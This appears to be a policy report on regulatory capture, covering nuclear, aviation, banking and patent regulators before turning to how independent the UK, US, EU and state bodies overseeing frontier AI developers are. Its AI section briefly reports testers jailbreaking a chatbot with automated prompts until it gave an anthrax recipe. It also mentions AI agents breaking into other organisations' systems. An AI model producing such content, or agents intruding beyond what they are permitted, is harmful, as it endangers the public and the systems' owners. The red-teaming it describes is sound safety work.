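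Existing safety rules remain in force for now. The Interior Department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks" as part of the merger. But the department has separately proposed loosening its 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, and describes the proposal as consistent with the July order. It could have proposed this change without the merger, so the proposal is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of the merger's effects.

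### What separation fixed

Officials who collect royalties still work in a separate agency from those who inspect rigs, though Carrigan's account suggests that the two groups had worked largely apart even before 2010. The safety bureau had its own director for nearly 15 years, so at least an inspector's superior was not also responsible for selling leases. But the interior secretary remained responsible for both safety and leasing, and because a secretary had created the bureau by order, a later one could abolish it the same way. If Congress had established the bureau by statute, Burgum would have needed Congress's agreement to abolish it, whether or not the bureau was a legal person.

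In aviation, the 1996 change made it harder for the FAA to defend a decision by citing a duty to promote flying, but it did not reduce the FAA's dependence on Boeing for engineers and information. The 2020 law addressed that dependence more directly, but Boeing still pays the people who do the delegated work. Making the FAA a corporation would not change this, since the agency has had considerable freedom over hiring and contracts since 1996. To check more of Boeing's work itself, the FAA would need the money to employ many more engineers.

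## Why do regulators come to serve the firms they regulate?

A regulator can come to serve the firms it regulates without anyone taking a bribe. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, rely on firms for information or money, or face pressure from politicians whom the firms support. They may also come to see risks as the firms do, or lack the time and training to check what firms tell them. The statistical evidence is strongest for jobs and political pressure, though the findings on jobs are mixed. Separate legal personality could ease shortages of skilled staff, but it does little about most of the other causes and can leave a regulator more dependent on industry fees.

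### The price of silence

The best-known economic model of capture, from Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), has three parties: Congress, a firm and a regulatory agency. Congress sets the terms on which the firm operates but does not know its true costs. The firm knows them, and earns extra profit by passing off low costs as high ones. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs, which it can hide but cannot fabricate. If the agency reports the proof, the firm loses the extra profit.

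The firm will therefore pay for silence, in money or future jobs. But covert payments are wasteful. A company may have to pass the money through a consultant or create a post it does not need, so a benefit worth $1 to the official costs the company more than $1. The official stays honest if:

R ≥ G / (1 + λ)

Here G is the firm's gain if the official stays silent, and 1 + λ is what the firm must spend to give the official $1 of benefit. R is the official's gain from reporting rather than staying silent, excluding anything the firm offers. In the model, R is extra pay from Congress. For a real inspector, it could also include promotion, self-respect and a lower risk of prison.

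Suppose an inspector finds a fault that would cost a reactor's owner $12 million to repair, and the owner has to spend $3 to give the inspector $1 of benefit. The owner can offer at most $4 million worth, so honesty has to be worth at least that much to the inspector. Higher stakes and easier payment both raise the figure:

| Owner's gain from silence | Cost of giving the inspector $1 | What honesty must be worth |
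|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $3.00 | $4 million |
| $60 million | $3.00 | $20 million |
| $12 million | $1.50 | $8 million |
| $60 million | $1.50 | $40 million |

Governments do not pay inspectors millions of dollars for a report. When the stakes are high, an inspector's honesty has to depend mostly on conscience and the risk of punishment, unless the government can make the inspector's silence less valuable to the firm.

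Laffont and Tirole expect governments to guard against capture by letting a firm keep less of what it saves by cutting costs. The firm then has less profit to protect, but also less reason to be efficient. Fines create a similar trade-off for a safety regulator. A bigger fine gives a company more reason to repair faults before anyone finds them, but also to bribe an inspector who has found one. A second inspection avoids this trade-off. If another inspector would find the fault three times out of four, the first inspector's silence is worth only $3 million to the owner. The amount needed to keep the first inspector honest then falls from $4 million to $1 million, as long as the owner cannot bribe the second inspector too.

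Laffont and Tirole also reject the idea that regulation favours whichever group would pay the most for it. In their model, a group has more power if it benefits when Congress knows less than the industry does. On that reasoning, a firm that wants to hide a fault has an advantage over neighbours who want to expose it, even if the neighbours care more.

The model explains why officials might hide what they know, but not why some never investigate or why others sincerely agree with the firm. The last two were common in the nuclear, aviation and oil cases.

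### Jobs after office

A company can reward an official with a future job. This is usually legal, and it costs the company little because it gets the official's work in return. The two don't need to strike a bargain, because an official who expects to leave in two years already has a reason not to annoy likely employers.

Jeffrey Merrifield, an American nuclear commissioner, voted on matters affecting companies he was negotiating jobs with. He ignored advice from the commission's general counsel, according to POGO, a watchdog group whose complaint led to the investigation. He then took a job that one of the companies had created for him. Cases this blatant are rare, but moves into the industry are common. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door* reports that over five years, former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed 789 notices that they intended to represent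 outside companies before the agency, some within days of leaving. The notices do not show whether anyone had favoured a future client while at the SEC.

Better evidence comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether inventors get patents, and many leave to join the law firms that file inventors' applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

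Overall, 63 per cent of the applications succeeded. Examiners who later left for a law firm had a grant rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that hired them than for other firms. The smaller figure comes from comparing how the same examiner treated the future employer and other firms, after adjusting for differences between firms. The office allocates applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick the easy ones from firms they liked.

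An innocent explanation is that examiners come to admire firms that submit good applications, and later join them. Several of Tabakovic and Wollmann's results count against it:

- Examiners were also lenient to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points. They could not know in advance which local firm would have a vacancy.
- The favouritism was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners.
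- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
- Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations in later patents, so they were probably of lower quality.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job changes decisions, but safety regulation differs from patent examination in two important ways. A junior patent examiner in practice decides alone, because overworked supervisors approve most decisions without much checking, whereas many people review a reactor licence. An examiner who grants a bad patent also feels less guilt than an inspector who approves a bad weld.

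Tabakovic and Wollmann caution against treating their findings as a case for banning such moves. A ban could put talented people off joining the office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. In some agencies, that hope may also make regulators tougher. DeHaan and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Tabakovic and Wollmann, found that law firms defending companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher lawyers, presumably because those lawyers knew how to build a strong case.

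The two findings are compatible, because the SEC study measured how harsh lawyers were in general, not whether they went easier on particular firms. In 2015, Elisabeth Kempf found both effects at private credit rating agencies. Analysts who later joined companies they rated were somewhat generous to those companies but more accurate than their colleagues overall. An ambitious official may likewise do excellent work on most cases and still make an exception for one company, and in safety regulation that could be the case that matters.

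### The same banks under two supervisors

The revolving door looks less harmful in a study of American bank supervision. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used a rule that makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because banks could not choose the more lenient supervisor when they were in trouble, any consistent difference in ratings had to come from the supervisors.

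Examiners rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger). In a 2013 version of the paper, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 per cent. State supervisors made slightly more of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

The gap between state and federal ratings seems to reflect state leniency rather than federal harshness. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a bank that the state had rated more generously than the federal supervisor had was more likely to get into serious trouble later. Banks also did not lend less after federal examinations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that leniency caused the failures.

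They then looked for the reasons:

| Possible reason | What went with greater leniency by state supervisors |
|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | High local unemployment, the strongest factor, and falling house prices |
| Weak skills | Less spending on training and fewer examiners with over five years' experience |
| Small budgets and few staff | No clear pattern |
| General corruption in the state | No clear pattern in measures such as officials' convictions |
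| Jobs in finance | Fewer examiners leaving for the industry, the opposite of what the revolving door predicts |

The last result is weaker than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues traced examiners' later careers through online CVs and treated a move into finance as a sign of both talent and temptation. If talented examiners are stricter but go easy on future employers, the two effects partly cancel out in a state's average. The patent study could separate these effects because it followed individual officials and firms. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues also said that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but a year later they found no support for corruption as an explanation.

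The finding about unemployment is more robust. State supervisors were more lenient with banks when closing one would have cost local jobs. This may not be capture, because the officials may have been protecting their neighbours rather than the banks, but a failing bank gets the same leniency either way. The finding matters for safety because an official who worries about shutting a town's only large employer faces the same dilemma.

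### Information that only the firm has

A regulator learns much of what it knows about an industry from documents written by firms, which choose which tests to run and how to describe the results. Boeing exploited this in its handling of MCAS, as did TEPCO when it delayed sharing its tsunami estimate. Brookings recounts that four Japanese nuclear companies admitted in 2002 to hiding evidence of cracks from the regulator, and that seven of the country's 12 utilities admitted in 2007 to falsifying safety records.

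Regulators can also fall into the habit of relying on firms' information when nobody is lying. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear plant safety checks system under fire* describes an audit of how the NRC extended old reactors' licences. The commission's inspector general examined 458 passages from its reports in 13 cases and found that 98 per cent did not adequately document or support the staff's conclusions. There was little evidence that the staff had checked ageing safety systems for themselves. They may have done so without recording it, but an outsider could not have told from the reports.

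One objection to this explanation is that a regulator can be fooled without being captured. Dependence on the firm's information becomes capture only if the firm uses it to shift policy, or if officials stop asking questions to keep the information coming. Knowing more about a firm also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will be strict. Defenders of state bank supervision argue that local examiners know their banks better, but those examiners were more lenient.

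### Fees from the industry

A regulator funded by industry fees may worry about losing income if it closes a plant or drives a firm away. Brookings noted that the NRC got 90 per cent of its funding from the industry and thought this might compromise it. Firms that pay for inspections also have a reason to want fewer. During President Trump's first term, the NRC's staff proposed shortening some annual inspections and carrying out others every three years instead of two. According to Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs*, the industry had pressed for cuts because it considered inspections a financial burden. The NRC's staff were considerably divided over the proposal. Cheap gas was also reducing the plants' profits at the time, so the industry might have wanted cuts even if it had not been paying for the inspections.

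The bank study is a better test, but not a decisive one. State supervisors charge banks fees that rise with the bank's size, while the federal supervisors in the study charged nothing for examinations. State supervisors were especially lenient towards large banks. Fee dependence would explain this, but so could the fact that large banks employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily afford to switch supervisors.

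The main danger of fee funding may arise when firms can switch regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision because its existing supervisors were scrutinising it more closely, according to an official inquiry that Agarwal and colleagues cite. A regulator that depends on fees has to compete for firms if they can leave. An American nuclear operator cannot choose another regulator, and if the law sets the fee, it cannot withhold payment. Britain's nuclear regulator gets almost all its funding from industry charges and still prosecutes the largest sites it regulates. Fees therefore look fairly safe where they are compulsory and firms cannot switch regulators.

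### Pressure through politicians

Firms can also influence a regulator through the politicians who control its budget and choose its leaders. The American nuclear industry spent nearly $54 million on lobbying Congress in 2010 and employed 12 former members of Congress as lobbyists, according to Brookings.

Spending on this scale may sway the regulator even if no politician ever contacts it. Gordon and Hafer (2005) argue in *Flexing Muscle* that companies use large political donations to signal that they are willing and able to fight the regulator. An agency with limited time will then prefer to inspect companies that are less likely to fight. The theory predicts that the biggest donors will follow the rules less closely yet receive less monitoring, and that companies with problems the public can already see will cut their political spending.

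Gordon and Hafer tested this on NRC inspections of 63 privately run nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second. Another possible explanation is that big donors are big companies, which the NRC may have had good reasons to inspect less. That would be more convincing if the big donors had also complied better, but compliance is hard to measure when inspectors look at some plants less than others.

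The NRC's commissioners then had strong protection from dismissal by the president. If Gordon and Hafer are right, that protection did not stop firms from discouraging inspections.

Environmental enforcement shows a similar pattern. The finance scholar Amanda Heitz found that politically connected firms faced fewer actions from the Environmental Protection Agency and paid lower fines, even though their emissions of the pollutants she examined were no different (Tulane University's *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* (2021)). This makes it harder to argue that the connected firms were simply cleaner.

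Political pressure can also make regulators harsher. Cohen and Li found in *The Political Economy of Antibribery Enforcement* that American anti-bribery cases against foreign firms became 23 per cent more likely in a senator's state before an election, while cases against comparable domestic firms did not increase. *Power Play*, a study of electric utilities, acknowledges that sceptics doubt donations buy much influence. Companies may donate because their rivals do, and a politician may vote the same way regardless. This objection applies less to Gordon and Hafer's argument, because a donation can frighten a regulator even if it never changes a vote.

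One possible defence is a long term of office. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, a study of American electricity regulators, starts from the hypothesis that officials feel less pressure from politicians when their reappointment is further away.

### A shared outlook

Regulators and firms often hire from the same universities and spend years discussing the same technology. Officials may gradually accept the industry's view of which risks are serious and which precautions cost too much. This can happen without anyone rewarding them, because they believe that view is right.

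For example, in the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drew up an emergency order to shut the plant. Senior officials held off, partly because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances, according to a report by the NRC's inspector general cited in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel.

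The officials had taken on one of the company's concerns as their own. But the inspectors did not share this outlook and wanted to shut the plant. In a survey that year, nearly half of the NRC's employees said that raising safety concerns might damage their careers, and employees with that fear had not adopted their managers' view.

Evidence for this cause comes mostly from individual cases, because outlook is hard to measure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research by Randall and Thomas, who argue that hiring SEC division heads through the revolving door may expose the agency to cultural bias. The bank study is evidence against this cause. If contact with an industry gradually made officials lenient, experienced examiners should have been the most lenient, but states with more of them were stricter. Experience seems to have taught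 these examiners how banks hide problems more than it made them sympathise with bankers.

### Too few people, or too little training

An understaffed regulator has to accept more of what firms tell it. An industry that wants weak regulation can therefore get it by persuading politicians to keep the regulator's budget small.

Less frequent scrutiny seems to make supervision more lenient. State and federal supervisors used to examine the same banks in each round, but then began taking turns, which saved money. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks for two years before and after the change with similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. Once the tougher supervisor came only half as often, the affected banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital.

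In the same study, states that spent more of their budget on training were stricter, but states with more examiners per bank were not. An agency can therefore be large and still lack people who know what to look for. That shortage is as much a problem of pay and careers as of headcount.

### Where legal personality would help

Separate legal personality would affect these causes unevenly:

| Cause | Likely effect of personality | Reason |
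|---|---|---|
| Jobs after office | Could go either way | Freedom over pay makes outside offers less tempting, but civil service rules on later jobs may no longer apply |
| The firm's information | Little change | A regulator can hire its own experts more easily, but powers to demand evidence come from statute |
| Industry fees | Can make dependence worse | Governments may expect a separate body to pay its own way |
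| Politicians | Mostly unchanged | A minister loses the default power to give orders, but politicians keep control of appointments and budgets |
| Shared outlook | Mostly unchanged | The regulator still recruits from the same small group of specialists |
| Understaffing | Weakens it, if there is money | A regulator can offer competitive salaries and hire quickly |

Separate legal personality could help most by giving a regulator freedom over pay. At the top of the ranges in the patent study, a new attorney earns $56,000 a year more than an examiner. If the patent office could pay that examiner $140,000, the gap would fall to $20,000, and the examiner would gain much less by pleasing a future employer. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a higher salary also raises the value of honesty, but only if officials who hide evidence are likely to lose their jobs. But a legislature could give the same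 freedom over pay to a body without separate personality.

That freedom is risky because civil service rules may not clearly cover a separate body's staff, as in France. If a new corporation's founding law has no rules on later employment, its engineers could join a regulated firm the week after they approve that firm's product. The founding law would need its own rules on job negotiations and waiting periods, and pay would need to be high enough that people still apply.

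A regulator's legal form does not by itself determine whether it charges fees. In the bank study, the state supervisors that charged fees were generally part of state government, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a separate legal person, charged nothing for its examinations. A legislature that creates a corporation can fund it from taxes or through a compulsory levy that firms cannot negotiate. The danger is that the legislature treats incorporation as a reason to stop funding the regulator, which must then raise the money from firms that might move elsewhere.

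## How independent are the bodies that oversee frontier AI developers today?

None of the main bodies that oversee frontier AI developers has separate legal personality, and only some of them are regulators. The EU's AI Office can demand information and models from developers, and American state authorities can seek penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are testing institutes. They examine models that developers choose to share, and they cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. They give no orders that anyone could overrule, but anyone who wants to weaken them can cut off their access to models.

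### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the institute in 2023 to find out what harm the most advanced models could do. Its staff try to get past the models' safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which four experts sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The article reports roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Mint's *AI oversight* gives £240 million in 2025 and about £66 million a year, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods.

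Legally, the institute is part of a government department. No statute sets out its duties, guarantees its budget or protects its director from dismissal. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Andy Burnham abolished that department when he became prime minister in July 2026. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute is now in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to pursue AI's benefits for growth.

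The institute's new department also promotes the AI industry. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The two departments also share control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was involved in both testing AI and promoting it, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a job that included economic growth. When she stepped back from both roles, Narayan praised her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The double role had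 the advantage of giving the testers a direct route to the prime minister. But anyone in that position who found a serious fault in a model would have had to report it to a government that was also relying on their advice about growth.

This overlap began before the move to the Cabinet Office. In February 2025 the science department changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The press release announcing the change, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy. Ministers said the institute's work would not change, but they also expected it to raise public confidence in AI and so increase its use, which gives the institute a reason to be reassuring.

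Some outsiders would go further. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to help build up British companies that test AI, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. Promoting companies that test AI is safer than promoting companies that develop it, because testing companies gain from stricter checks. But testing companies would also be selling their services to developers, and an institute that wanted them to succeed might hesitate to say their tests were poor.

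Japan's nuclear inspectors worked in the economy ministry, which had a similar mix of duties. But a bad test result would harm British ministers much less than a closed reactor harmed that ministry, because the largest AI developers are foreign-owned and the institute has no power to refuse a licence. Ministers could still lose the goodwill of companies that they want to invest in Britain and that supply the models for testing.

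The reorganisation is probably the better argument for giving the institute separate legal personality, because a statutory corporation would have kept its employees and contracts while the ministry above it changed. Two weeks after Burnham announced the reorganisation, MPs complained that nobody had explained where the abolished department's staff would go (Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. Raconteur reports that Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, said civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

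### Access by permission

The institute can test models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, but these agreements have never been fully reliable. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute do this testing, although companies had agreed to it at an international summit the previous November.

The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. By September it was struggling to get access:

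| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first |
| 22 September | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them |
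| 11 October | The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision |
| 12 October | Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

The first refusal came from Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that the company had let no organisation outside the United States see Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that similar American bodies got access, and that the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

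The second refusal came from the US government. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the institute, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official defended it by saying that the developers were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure models were secure before companies shared them abroad, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is less clear how much testing the institute missed. British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release earlier that month.

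Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, a long time for an institute that is supposed to test models before their public release. The remedy was also political. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan lobbied for the reversal and credited a meeting between King Charles, ministers and technology executives with helping to secure it. Asked how long the access would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it depended on other countries' technology.

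Legal personality would not have helped here, because a developer can refuse to share a model with a corporation as easily as with a unit of the Cabinet Office. A legal right to test would help more. Parliament could, for example, forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the institute had examined it. Even that would not fully solve the problem that arose in September. If the US government told a developer not to share a model, and British law barred the developer from selling it without sharing it, the developer might leave Britain out of the launch. The threat of losing British customers would matter somewhat to a company, but probably little to the White House.

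British ministers have been considering compulsory rules for AI developers but have not committed to them. In August Narayan said he would look at compulsory testing if it came to seem the right mechanism (ITPro's *Reports*). In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A Commons committee has since asked for a separate statutory regulator alongside the government's AI institute.

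Britain already has one regulator with separate legal personality that deals with these companies. Its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, can fine firms that misuse personal data. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the Office said it was in regular contact with both companies and was watching developments. But its powers concern personal data, so it has no general authority to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

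### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The Biden administration created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

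In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the centre its present name and a more commercial mission. It became the industry's main government contact for testing and was given the job of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Unlike the British institute, whose parent department promotes AI, the American centre has a promotional task in its own mandate. The Commerce Department also promotes AI, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme for exporting American AI systems, from chips to applications.

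The centre also has a small budget, about $10 million for 2026 according to the Indian Express and Mint. Britain's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the Indian Express's exchange rate, almost nine times as much, even though nearly all the leading Western developers are American. A testing body with so little money has to choose what to examine, and it has more reason to accept a developer's own results on the rest.

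One of the centre's best-known publications, a September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, found the company's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct, but publishing it did not conflict with the Commerce Department's interests. A critical report on an American company whose products the department wanted to help sell abroad would be better evidence of independence.

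In 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a developer from distributing a model when it temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It did not act through the centre. According to Business Standard, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a ban can apply to people inside the United States, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner there as an export.

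This was a far harsher measure than anything a testing centre could take. It shows political control and is hard to see as capture by Anthropic, which lost foreign users while the restriction lasted. Officials who answer to the president imposed the restriction and later lifted it, and neither step required an independent body to find that the model was dangerous or had become safe. Export controls are also a poor substitute for safety regulation, because they restrict which foreigners may use a model but let American customers keep using the same model with the same faults.

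Other federal measures have mixed persuasion with instruction. In August 2026 White House officials met the leading developers to persuade them to submit models for security tests, which reports suggested would remain voluntary. In October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Neither step made the centre a regulator. An order to report incidents is also weak without a penalty for ignoring it, and Congress has not given the centre power to fine anyone.

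### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Under the Act, these companies must, for example, document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

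Since that date it can:

- require a developer to provide documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access that can extend to the source code;
- require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market;
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

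A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. Refusing to let the office evaluate a model is itself a ground for a fine. Britain's institute would have been in a much stronger position in September with a power like this.

The Commission had held its new powers for only four months by the end of November, so its use of them is weak evidence of how strict it will be. Before it can fine a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. For models they put on the market before August 2025, developers also have until August 2027 to comply.

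The office's independence is easier to assess from its structure. The Commission formally decides whether to fine a developer, and its commissioners are also responsible for trade and industrial policy. If the American government threatened tariffs over a fine against OpenAI, for example, the commissioners would have to weigh the safety case for the fine against the interests of European exporters. Such pressure is a realistic danger. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU had already written to the Commission to oppose the code of practice that the office was preparing for developers.

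The AI Office itself also promotes AI, with teams for innovation and for the use of AI in areas such as health care alongside those for safety and compliance. Its parent department runs the Commission's plan to build large computing centres where European companies can train models. EU law does not require the AI Office to be completely independent, as it does data protection authorities. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other parts to act independently and impartially, but places no similar requirement on the Commission.

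Campaigners have complained more about companies' influence over the office than about commissioners' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that developers had privileged access while the office prepared the code of practice, including workshops with the experts drafting it. Most of the nearly 1,000 people and organisations that took part in the process had no such meetings.

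The developers had information that the drafters needed, so meeting them separately was not improper in itself. Independent academics led the drafting, and Meta refused to sign the final code because it thought the code went beyond the Act. This is evidence that the industry did not get everything it wanted. To show capture, the campaigners would have to identify requirements in the public interest that the drafters weakened because of what the developers told them. Comparing successive drafts can show that a requirement was weakened, but not as easily why.

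### The American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

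New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. In New York, too, the attorney general sues for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither of these state agencies has the task of promoting AI, so on that point both are more independent than any of the three larger bodies. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so the governor cannot dismiss the official who brings the cases. But the laws mostly entitle the states to documents and incident reports, and give them no right to test a model. An agency that relies on developers' own accounts of their safety is in much the same position as the American aviation regulator was with Boeing, but with fewer engineers of its own.

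The more immediate threat to the states comes from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department, which houses the federal testing centre, to identify state laws that it considered too burdensome.

The table compares the bodies as they stood at the end of November 2026:

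| Body | Legal form | What its parent promotes | Resources | Power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unit of the Cabinet Office | Economic growth from AI and its use in government | About £66 million a year, roughly 100 staff | None | Voluntary, interrupted in September 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unit of a Commerce Department agency | Exports of American AI | About $10 million in 2026 | None of its own, though its department can control exports | Voluntary agreements |
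| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | European AI companies and computing centres | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can fine and restrict | Legal right since August 2026 |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Parts of the state government | Not AI | Within existing state bodies | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | None, but receives incident reports |
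| New York's new office and attorney general | Parts of the state government | Not AI | Within existing state bodies | Penalties of up to $3 million from 2027 | None, but will receive incident reports |

### Are these bodies exposed to capture?

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a testing institute depends on each of them for access. If Britain's institute annoys Anthropic, it may lose access to some of the most capable models in the world. Its staff would understand this without being threatened. They could soften a sentence or delay a publication to keep access to the next model, and the result would look like ordinary tact. The September episode shows that access can disappear, but it is not evidence that the institute has ever given a favourable report in exchange for access.

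Pay adds to the dependence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. According to Mint, many of its staff came from AI safety organisations, universities or companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut. People who accept less money to test models probably care about the work, which should make them harder to influence. But the same companies remain the obvious employers for anyone who later wants a higher salary. Researchers would need records of who tested which model and where they worked next to check for favouritism, as has been done with American patent examiners.

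The most prominent moves have involved politicians and advisers. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and George Osborne, a former finance minister, has joined OpenAI (Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced it had hired Matt Clifford to manage its relations with governments outside the United States. Clifford had advised two prime ministers on AI, written the government's AI plan, and helped shape the task force that became the institute (Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs*, 2026).

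Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky scientific research, and at first he meant to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The science minister, McDonald (2026), set out the timeline in the government's reply. Officials learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, under which Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The appointment became public on 2 September, Onwurah wrote on 4 September, and Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor, and ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic during that time.

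Officials had thought for a month that the conflict of interest was manageable, but Clifford left within days of it becoming public. Parliament's attention seems to have mattered more than the private safeguards. ARIA's status as a statutory corporation made no difference to whether its chair could work for a developer. However, ARIA is not a regulator, and nothing in the letters shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he was at ARIA.

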